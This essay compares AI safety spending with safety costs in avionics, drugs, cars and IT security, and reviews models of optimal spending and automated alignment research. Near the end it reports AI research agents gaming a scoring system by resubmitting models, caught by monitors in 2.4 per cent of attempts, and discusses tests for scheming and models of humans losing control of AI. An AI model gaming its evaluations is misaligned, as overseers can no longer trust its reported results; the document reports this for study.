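Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, call verification "the heaviest task" in developing avionics software. Developers must also keep controlled records of each test's inputs, steps, and expected and actual outcomes, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) reports, from its authors' experience, that testing against low-level requirements alone takes an average of two days per function (a small unit of a program). At that rate, a program with 5,000 functions would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 person-years.

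The seven-to-one figure is weak evidence of what a typical project spends. It is a maximum, and Moy and Ledinot took it from a NASA call for research proposals. People writing such calls tend to stress how big a problem is. Moy also works for AdaCore, which makes verification tools.

Not all verification is safety spending, either. Video game makers also test their software, so the purpose test counts only the checking that developers wouldn't do if they weren't concerned about safety. IBM's *DO-178C compliance*, a vendor's page, gives a closer measure. It says that projects that have to comply could cost 25 to 40 per cent more than projects that don't. The extra cost would be 20 to 29 per cent of the compliant project's total (25/125 to 40/140).

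The two figures can hardly describe the same project. Suppose a program costs $100 without certification and $140 with it. At a ratio of seven to one, verification accounts for $122.50 of the $140. If the extra $40 all went to verification, then verification would account for $82.50 of the uncertified program's $100, far more than I would expect for ordinary software. The higher figure probably describes the most critical programs and IBM's figure describes a broader mix, although one of them could be wrong.

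*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a software verification tool, reports that certifying a complex system whose failure would be catastrophic costs more than $25 million and typically takes at least five years. Developers of such systems produce only 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at an effective cost of about $100 per line.

No published figure has turned up for certification's share of the cost of a whole new aircraft programme, and the software figures can't be used instead. If an airliner cost $10 billion to develop and had 20 systems that each cost $25 million to certify, certifying them would take 5 per cent of the budget. Every input except the $25 million is invented, and the calculation leaves out flight tests and tests of the wings and engines. But it shows that certification's share of the software budget can be very different from its share of the whole programme's budget.

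### Medicines

Drug companies spend about half of their R&D money on clinical trials before approval. The figures in the table are from PhRMA (2022), a trade association of drug companies, and cover its members' spending in 2021.

| Stage | What it mainly tests | Spending | Share of R&D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-clinical | Effects in the laboratory and in animals, including poisoning | $15.1 billion | 14.7% |
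| Phase I | Safe doses in a small group of people | $9.2 billion | 9.0% |
| Phase II | Signs that the drug works, and side effects | $11.8 billion | 11.5% |
| Phase III | Whether it works in a large group, and less common side effects | $29.4 billion | 28.7% |
| Approval | The regulator's review of the evidence | $5.0 billion | 4.9% |
| Phase IV | Effects after the drug is on sale | $13.2 billion | 12.9% |
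| Uncategorized | | $18.6 billion | 18.2% |

Phases I to III make up 49 per cent of the total, or 62 per cent with Phase IV. Excluding uncategorized money from the total raises these shares to 60 and 76 per cent. *Always Innovating* (2025), from the industry's international federation, IFPMA, also describes late-stage clinical development as often the most expensive phase of R&D.

None of these percentages is safety's share, because trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, usually in the same patients. A company that ignored side effects would still have to run trials to persuade doctors to prescribe its drug.

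The purpose test can sometimes split a trial's cost between safety and efficacy. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, because solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ruling out a side effect that affects more than one patient in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients. If 1,000 patients would be enough to show that the drug works, the other 2,000 are there for safety, and roughly two thirds of the trial's cost is safety spending. But if the drug's benefit is so small that detecting it also takes 3,000 patients, the safety evidence adds almost nothing to the cost.

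Counting Phase I alone as safety gives 9 per cent of R&D, and counting all four phases gives 62 per cent. The true share is probably between these, but the survey can't narrow it down. Efficacy is also partly a safety issue, since a useless drug harms patients who take it instead of one that works. Training AI models to follow instructions is hard to classify for the same reason.

### Cars

Cars have the best data. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pays contractors to take vehicles apart, weigh each component and estimate the cost of its materials, labour and tooling. NHTSA then multiplies this estimate by 1.51 to cover the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup.

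Simons (2024) calculated in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* that equipment linked to the US federal safety standards added $2,428 to the cost of the average passenger car of model year 2019. That was 9.2 per cent of the average price of $26,385, so buyers paid about $1 for safety equipment for every $10 they spent on the rest of the car. For light trucks and vans, the equipment cost $2,269, or 5.9 per cent of the average price. The percentage is lower mostly because these vehicles are more expensive.

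Manufacturers were already fitting some of the equipment before the regulator proposed to require it. If they would have kept doing so at the same rate, as Simons assumes, the rules account for only $1,604 of the $2,428, or 6.1 per cent of the price of a car. Antilock brakes are the most expensive item at $402, but the rules account for only $93 of that because so many cars already had them.

The $1,604 figure is the one to use for the cost of regulation, but $2,428 is the better basis for calculating safety's share of a car's price, because an airbag protects people whether or not the law required it.

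The true share is higher than even the larger figure of 9.2 per cent, because Simons leaves out equipment that every car already had in 1965, including basic hydraulic brakes, the most important safety system in a car. He also leaves out automatic braking, lane keeping and other newer systems that no federal standard covered at the time. How much higher is difficult to say, because the cost of brakes is hard to separate from the cost of the car.

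### Security in software

The usual figures for software come from surveys of company security chiefs. These surveys measure what organisations spend on protecting their own computers, so the comparable figure for AI is security spending, not safety spending as a whole.

IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) puts security at 10.9 per cent of information technology (IT) budgets, down from 11.9 per cent a year earlier, and at 0.69 per cent of revenue. The figures are averages of what 587 security chiefs reported about their own organisations. IANS Research and Artico Search, which CIO Dive describes as a cybersecurity firm and an executive search firm, sponsored the report. Security chiefs are a market for both firms, and the report says its data can be used to argue for bigger budgets. These interests are a reason to look at other surveys, though they don't show that the data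 are wrong.

*Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), reports that cybersecurity made up 9 per cent of IT investment in 2023, based on 1,350 organisations. ENISA's newer edition, *NIS Investments 2025*, breaks the share down by sector, so it is a better starting point for figures on banks or hospitals.

Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a much lower share from another survey, the 2026 benchmark by RH-ISAC, a group of retail and hospitality companies that share information about threats. Security took 5.8 per cent of IT budgets and 0.75 per cent of revenue, while IT as a whole took 3.9 per cent of revenue.

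Those three averages don't agree, because 0.75 divided by 3.9 is 19 per cent, not 5.8 per cent. An average of many companies' percentages needn't equal the percentage for all of them combined, and different companies may have answered different questions. Some may also keep part of their security budget outside IT. An estimator could accurately cite either 6 or 19 per cent from the same survey.

### The figures side by side

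The table adds the central estimate for AI companies outside China. A dagger (†) marks a cell that can't be compared with AI.

| Industry | Share | What is counted | Who must pay | Approval before sale? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight software, all verification | Up to 88%† | Verification ÷ all software development, including ordinary testing† | Developer | Yes |
| Flight software, added cost | 20–29% | Extra cost of complying ÷ total project cost | Developer | Yes |
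| Medicines | 49%† | Trials before approval, for safety and efficacy ÷ R&D† | Drug company | Yes |
| Passenger cars | 9.2%† | Safety equipment ÷ price of one car† | Manufacturer, then buyer | No, the manufacturer certifies its own cars |
| Light trucks and vans | 5.9%† | Safety equipment ÷ price of one vehicle† | Manufacturer, then buyer | No, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
| IT security | 6–11%† | Security ÷ IT budget of the organisation† | User of the software, not its maker† | Usually no |
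| AI | About 2% | Middle safety spending ÷ R&D | Developer, mostly by choice | Not in the United States |

Only the added cost of certifying flight software is nearly comparable with the AI figure. Both are meant to measure what a developer does beyond making a product that works, as a share of development costs. But the flight software figure comes from a vendor's page, which makes it one of the worst-sourced in the table. The figure for cars is much better supported, but it covers the cost of producing each car from a finished design, so it includes engineers' research only as part of the markup.

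Products that need approval before sale have the highest percentages in the table, but this doesn't show that requiring approval raises safety's share of costs. Those percentages include ordinary testing or tests of efficacy, and flight software and medicines differ from cars in many ways besides how governments approve them.

### Checking known hazards and researching unknown ones

Most safety spending in these industries goes to checking designs against known hazards. A car maker knows what happens in a side impact and can test a design by crashing a car with a dummy in it. The developers of the fuel warning know what the software should do and can test whether it does.

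Some AI safety work is like this. A company can ask its model for help with a weapon thousands of times and count how often it refuses. But nobody yet knows how to write a requirement such as "never deceives its users" so that a tester can confirm it has been met. Moy and Ledinot explain that when aircraft developers use mathematical proof in place of testing, they have to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and for most of them no one has specified a correct answer. So part of AI safety spending goes on working out what to check and how.

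Research costs also grow differently from verification costs. Developers have to verify every product, and the cost rises with the amount of code, but anyone can use a published research result. If ten companies each spend $50 million on verifying a product, the industry spends $500 million. If one company instead spends $50 million on a safety method that all ten can use, the industry spends a tenth as much and all ten products benefit. Comparing AI with industries that mostly verify therefore makes its ratio look worse than it is.

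This excuse doesn't apply to the part of AI safety that is already verification or routine protection. In the central estimate, evaluations, safeguards and monitoring cost Anthropic about $420 million, which is the middle total minus narrow research and security staff. That is 2.5 per cent of its estimated R&D, while certification adds 20 to 29 per cent to the cost of flight software. Anthropic's figure depends on assumed shares of staff and compute, but the true shares would have to be about eight times as high for it to reach 20 per cent.

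Aviation also shows that heavy spending on verification can leave errors in the requirements undetected. Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 that, since DO-178B came into use in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. They added that the errors found in working systems tend to be in the requirements, and that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. An AI company could likewise spend seven times as much on verification as on development and still omit an important requirement.

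### Old industries and new ones

An established industry gets more safety for its money because it has already made many of its mistakes and paid for much of the research. Its engineers also find cheaper ways to do the same checks. Airbus, for example, replaced some tests of its flight software with mathematical proof. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that this reduced the time and cost of verification, though Airbus has published no financial estimates. The paper cites industry surveys that found typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent.

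A saving like that lowers safety's share of costs without making anything less safe. If verification costs $7 for every $1 of other development and a new method cuts the cost of verification by 40 per cent, the ratio falls from 7:1 to 4.2:1, even though the same checks are done. At the French aircraft maker Dassault, automated proof takes one expert about a month to set up and then saves roughly a person-month on each release. The setup time cancels out the saving on the first release, but by the tenth the net saving is about nine person-months.

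The cost of safety equipment on the average passenger car also fell, from $607 in 1976 to $552 in 1985, in 2019 dollars. Simons attributes such falls mainly to manufacturers learning to make the parts more cheaply, and partly to smaller cars.

AI companies haven't had time for this kind of learning and still have most of the safety research to do, so 9 per cent of an AI budget would probably buy less protection than 9 per cent of the price of a car. In this respect, the comparison makes AI's ratio look better than it is.

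Older cars are a more lenient comparison for AI. The safety equipment on an average car cost $352 in 1968, when the first federal standards took effect, and almost seven times as much by 2019, after adjusting for inflation. If safety spending normally starts low and grows as regulators add rules, AI's low share may just reflect its age. The car figures are weak evidence for this, because cars were already an old product in 1968 and part of the rise comes from the method, which counts the equipment of 1965 as free. The early decades of motoring are also a poor standard for safety, because so many people died in them.

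### Paying for engineers and paying for chips

Flight software developers spend mainly on engineers, so moving an engineer from writing code to checking it noticeably raises the share of spending that goes to verification. At frontier AI companies, compute makes up about 74 per cent of estimated R&D spending, so the same move may barely change that share.

Including compute almost halves safety's share of Anthropic's estimated R&D spending. In the central case, its 530 safety and security staff cost $530 million, which is 11 per cent of its $4.9 billion of R&D spending other than compute. When compute is counted in both safety spending and total R&D, the share is about 6 per cent. If the staff count were the 119 that Glass.ai found, the share without compute would be 2.4 per cent.

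Removing compute gives a fairer comparison with flight software, but not with cars. A car's price includes its steel and engine, just as an AI company's R&D spending includes its chips, so there is no reason to exclude only the chips. Compute also affects risk, because it is much of what makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

The effect is largest with IT security, because surveys report security spending as a share of both revenue and IT spending. At the 0.69 per cent of revenue that IANS found, Anthropic would spend about $240 million a year on security, based on revenue of $35 billion. At 10.9 per cent of IT spending, it would spend about $1.95 billion if its $17.9 billion compute bill counts as IT. The second figure is eight times the first because computing makes up about half of Anthropic's total costs, whereas an ordinary company uses computers to support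 its business. Revenue is probably the safer denominator, but a company whose main asset is a file that thieves can copy may need to spend far more to protect it than a typical firm spends on security.

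## Judging whether AI safety spending is too low

People who quote the spending ratio usually want to show that AI safety needs more money. Their argument has three premises: AI companies spend far more on capability than on safety, comparable industries have much lower ratios, and AI is at least as dangerous as what those industries make.

The ratio is evidence only for the premise about AI companies, which the central estimate of about 48 to 1 supports reasonably well. The comparison with other industries is weaker, because few of their figures measure the same thing and nobody has shown that those industries spend the right amount. The premise about danger has to be based on estimates of risk, since a company's accounts can't show how likely its products are to kill people.

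Even if all three premises are true, AI safety might already have enough money. Spending is too low only if another dollar would buy more than a dollar's worth of risk reduction, and spending ratios don't measure that marginal return.

Airbags show how the marginal return can differ from the average. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so airbags are well worth the money. But if car makers spent another $6 billion on extra airbags and saved only 100 more people, each of those additional lives would cost $60 million. The extra money would be badly spent, even though the average cost per life would still be only $2.4 million.

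The same spending ratio can be fine for an AI company whose models draft text and reckless for one whose models run power grids.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability spending per year | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Safety spending per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Spending ratio | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
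| Average yearly loss from disasters | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Value of cutting the risk by a tenth | $10 million | $1 billion |

If another $10 million would cut either company's risk by a tenth, Company A would only break even, while the benefit to Company B would be 100 times the cost. But the riskier company shouldn't always be the one to spend more on safety. If nobody knows how to make Company B's models safer, the same $10 million might cut its risk by only 0.01 per cent, which is worth $1 million, so Company B would do better to stop its models being used on the power grid.

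### Jones's estimate of the right amount

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate the right amount of spending without using a ratio. He starts from the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the yearly US gross domestic product (GDP) of about $85,000 per person.

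Jones compares this with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk, on his figures, and Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit it. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that 4 per cent was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, or not at all. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra chance of survival helps. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, that point satisfies

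*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the risk, *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. For a rough lower bound, Jones sets *δ* at 1 per cent, *v* at 180 and *η* at 0.01, which gives about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

The full model also depends on how quickly the benefits of spending diminish. Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, and half of that is avoidable. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

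With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or a third, of the avoidable risk. The total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
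| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| A fifth of the risk is avoidable, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's also count | 29.5% |

More effective spending can raise or lower the best amount to spend. It isn't worth spending much if money achieves little, and a smaller sum is enough when it achieves a great deal.

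Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between zero and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. Fewer than 2 per cent of runs fell in between. Allowing risks of up to 10 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

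In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about 100 times the central estimate of global safety spending in 2026 under the middle boundary. It is also about three times what the frontier AI companies spend on R&D, so following his advice would make safety spending larger than capability spending.

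### Problems with the inputs

The model's baseline result, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year to remove a third of the risk, looks too high even given its own inputs. If removing the entire 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person, it is worth only about 12 per cent of GDP a year for ten years.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. It measures costs in units of ten years' income, but its value for a life, 180 units, is $10 million divided by one year's consumption. Using the same unit for both makes the benefit ten times smaller relative to the cost, and the best level of spending in the baseline falls to zero. A direct calculation gives the same result, since spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000.

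The corrected model can still justify huge sums, but only if the risk is higher. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 per cent. The best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. Jones told Gilson that even a 1 per cent risk would justify economically large action, but with these inputs it would not.

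Many people in the field give higher estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on small differences in the question's wording. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent gets an answer of zero with or without the correction.

The effectiveness of spending is even harder to estimate, because nobody has spent close to a year's GDP on AI safety. The baseline implies that the first $310 billion would remove only 0.7 per cent of the avoidable risk, which may well be too pessimistic. If researchers have a few excellent projects waiting for funds, the first extra $10 billion could remove more than that, and it would be worth spending even if the next $300 billion weren't. Jones had no data on the effect of spending at the present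 level, which is about 0.01 per cent of US GDP.

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objects that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the value Jones uses. The post's author replies that Jones is applying the US government's benchmarks for American lives. That seems to describe the paper correctly, but the objection still matters to a donor who could give to either cause, because AI safety spending could be worth its cost and still do less good than giving the same money to those charities.

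The model also assumes that AI will arrive and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. Delaying AI might reduce the risk with less spending, but it would also postpone the benefits. Jones has studied that trade-off separately, as Platypus Economics describes. With 10 per cent annual growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, humanity would have a two-thirds chance of surviving 40 years, and the survivors would be about 45 times richer. Whether to accept that risk depends largely on how much extra wealth improves the lives of people who are already rich, and on whether AI also cures diseases.

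Jones's argument about incentives doesn't depend on any of these numbers. He describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma: each company expects the danger to arrive whether or not it slows down, so it keeps racing. A company that cuts the risk of extinction pays the full cost of doing so, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Companies therefore probably spend less on safety than society as a whole would want, although the argument doesn't show how much less.

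Jones now works for a company with a stake in the answer. He is on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Platypus Economics, whose author is a friend of his, says the papers came before the move. It isn't clear which way this interest would push him. More concern about safety might help Anthropic's reputation, but Jones also suggests paying for safety research with a tax on GPUs, the AI chips that Anthropic uses in large numbers.

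### Gan's model of where the compute should come from

A company could also move compute to safety from its other uses. Gan models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, a regulator wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without taking too much away from customers or delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

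The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of a human programmer and ends when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company starts by using 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. In the model, a catastrophe means humans permanently losing control of AI.

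The chance of catastrophe in any month depends on three things:

- How capable the AI is, because a more capable system has more ways to escape control.
- How fast capability is rising, because training each stronger model is dangerous in itself.
- How much safety knowledge the company has built up, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

Gan assumes that half of the learning in safety research happens without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Under these assumptions, doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

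The main case allows customers to lose up to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If safety's share of compute is constant, this loss allows it to rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Using the same budget early lowers the probability further, to 51 per cent under the best schedule Gan found. That schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the rise in capability. Spending early works better because safety knowledge gained early protects for the rest of the takeoff, and because customers lose less when the models they miss out on are weaker.

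On this schedule, the ratio of capability to safety compute starts below 1.5 to 1 and ends at 10 to 1. The company follows its best available plan throughout, so an outsider who measured the ratio late in the period would misjudge how seriously the company took safety.

Gan's central question is whether the extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Cutting capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays the point when that research finishes and frees its compute for customers. If customers can use nearly all of that compute at once, they lose a lot from the delay, so the extra safety compute should come only from them. If they can't, capability research should contribute too. In the main case, the threshold is a customer share of 63.5 per cent after the takeoff period.

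When the safety budget is larger, a larger share of it should come from capability research, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more. The share should also be larger at a company that already does a lot of research, since giving up a little delays it less. If research takes more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute, capability research should contribute regardless of how much compute customers could use. Gan puts Anthropic above that threshold because at least 73 per cent of its compute spending doesn't serve paying customers, although not all of that is research.

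The fall from 75 to 51 per cent follows from Gan's assumptions and is not evidence that more safety compute would work. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent. The schedule that lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent would lower a starting risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent, and one of 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. In each case the plan removes a little under half of the accumulated hazard. The model supports only that proportion, and only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

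He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a version where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent.

### Required shares and a limit on risk

Several proposals would require developers to spend a fixed share on safety. Gan cites a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who want at least a third of AI R&D spending to go to safety and ethical use, a capability-to-safety ratio of no more than 2 to 1. If the frontier AI companies spend $100 billion on R&D in 2026, they would have to spend about $33 billion of it on safety and ethical use, or 16 times the central estimate of what companies outside China spend under the middle boundary. The true gap would be smaller, because "ethical use" would include work on bias and privacy, which makes it closer to the broad boundary.

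In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research that outsiders can see, and another to serving customers. It also proposed limiting which models companies may use for research and setting a monthly ceiling on risk. The customer minimum would limit capability research too. If, hypothetically, customers must get at least 40 per cent of compute and safety at least 20 per cent, capability research can get at most 40 per cent, so its ratio to safety can't exceed 2 to 1. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the group's Plan A would add an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI.

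A fixed share is simple, and an auditor could check it without estimating the probability of human extinction. But it treats Company A and Company B from the earlier example alike. Company A might have to waste money, while Company B could spend the required third on safety and keep running power grids with a model nobody understands.

Stuart Russell would instead limit the probability of disaster, as with nuclear meltdowns, and let the company decide how much to spend. In the webinar that Stellar Moments summarises, he suggests that the limit should depend on the harm. A system that impersonated a human once a month might be tolerable, but for human extinction he proposes a limit of a "one in 100 million chance per year".

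Russell's limit is far stricter than any required share of spending. The lowest probability of catastrophe in Gan's main tables is 14.5 per cent, which assumes a very large safety budget and cuts to capability research. Spread over roughly 23 months, that is about 8 per cent a year, or eight million times Russell's limit. In Jones's baseline, even infinite spending leaves a 0.5 per cent risk. If either model is roughly right, no safety budget would meet the limit, and companies would have to stop building this kind of system.

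Russell would probably accept that conclusion, since he doubts that anyone can give guarantees for a giant black box. In practice, the risk is hard to measure. Nuclear engineers can multiply the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI companies have no such rates for their models, and people who attack a model don't behave like random equipment failures. A regulator could refuse approval until the company can do the calculation, which would make the developer bear the consequences of not knowing the risk. But it would also have to refuse a harmless model if the developer couldn't do the calculation.

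He also recommends making companies liable for harm, so that they need insurance and insurers require safety measures. His example is the Boeing 737 Max 8, which he says bypassed proper certification. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the affair cost about $80 billion. A company that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to work out how much it would save by spending more on safety. But liability works less well for the worst cases, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe and nobody could sue after human extinction.

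### Whether safety research could use more money

One objection to any large increase is that there aren't enough qualified people to hire. At $1 million per person, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 safety researchers a year, whereas Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four leading companies. Salaries would rise long before the number of researchers did. This objection applies to spending $310 billion soon, but much less to doubling or tripling a budget of $3 billion. Money can also buy compute, security and training for newcomers, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to defensive work within months.

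Companies could also meet a spending requirement by relabelling existing work as safety. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on R&D, including $300 million on safety, and a new law requires it to spend a third on safety. If it reclassifies $3 billion of training on human feedback as safety work, its ratio of capability to safety spending falls from 32 to 1 to 2 to 1, even though its work hasn't changed. This would be hard for an auditor to catch. Gan notes that Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than distinguishing training from customer use.

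Requiring companies to open their safety research to outsiders, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would help because other researchers could judge which projects really are safety research. Governments show little sign of preparing to check. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors but, as Gan points out, does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

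Some genuine safety research can also speed up capability. To test how much this matters, Gan modelled a regulator who must choose fixed spending shares before knowing how safety research works. Across ten versions of the model in which safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing which version was true added at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. When safety work might advance capability, the added risk rose to as much as 5.9 points under the main budget.

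The result suggests that regulators would gain more from finding out which safety projects speed up capability than from measuring exactly how productive safety research is. It is a reason to choose projects carefully rather than to refuse funding altogether, since some projects, such as safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons, do little to make models more capable.

Cheaper research could also change how much money safety needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to fix ten common faults in other models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The three argue that progress on such faults still depends on how much time human researchers have, because someone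 has to think of a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works elsewhere without making the model worse at other things.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and scored it on several safety tests. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged across the tests so that failing to improve on any one of them gave zero. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

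The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. Together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the chips used for training, while each person cost up to $1,200.

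The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from their failures, while the people had only one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to score well by chance. The monitors also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score.

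In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the gap in overall alignment is probably larger.

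If safety research gets much cheaper, a company could keep its spending ratio and get far more safety for its money. It shouldn't necessarily spend less, though. In Jones's table, the best amount to spend roughly doubles as spending goes from ineffective to moderately effective, and falls only with further improvement. Agents also weaken the objection that researchers are scarce, because a company can turn money into research by buying compute.

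In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that cheap results could make people dangerously overconfident when research has no clear test of success. An AI agent can measure whether a model resists known jailbreaks, but deciding whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe to release takes judgement, and people often get this wrong without anyone noticing.

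They expect the errors in automated research to be especially hard to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. All three would miss it once in 1,000 times if the tests were independent, but once in ten if they shared the same flaw. A company that wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of missing the model by a factor of 100. Running 300 more tests with the same flaw wouldn't reduce that chance, however little they cost.

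The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't refute this, because they deliberately chose faults with good tests and say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. They also expect costs to rise for harder problems. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. To study those, an agent that now tries hundreds of ideas at half an hour each would need many long runs to test a single idea. The $4 an hour covers only the agent's thinking, and the compute for those runs would probably cost far more.
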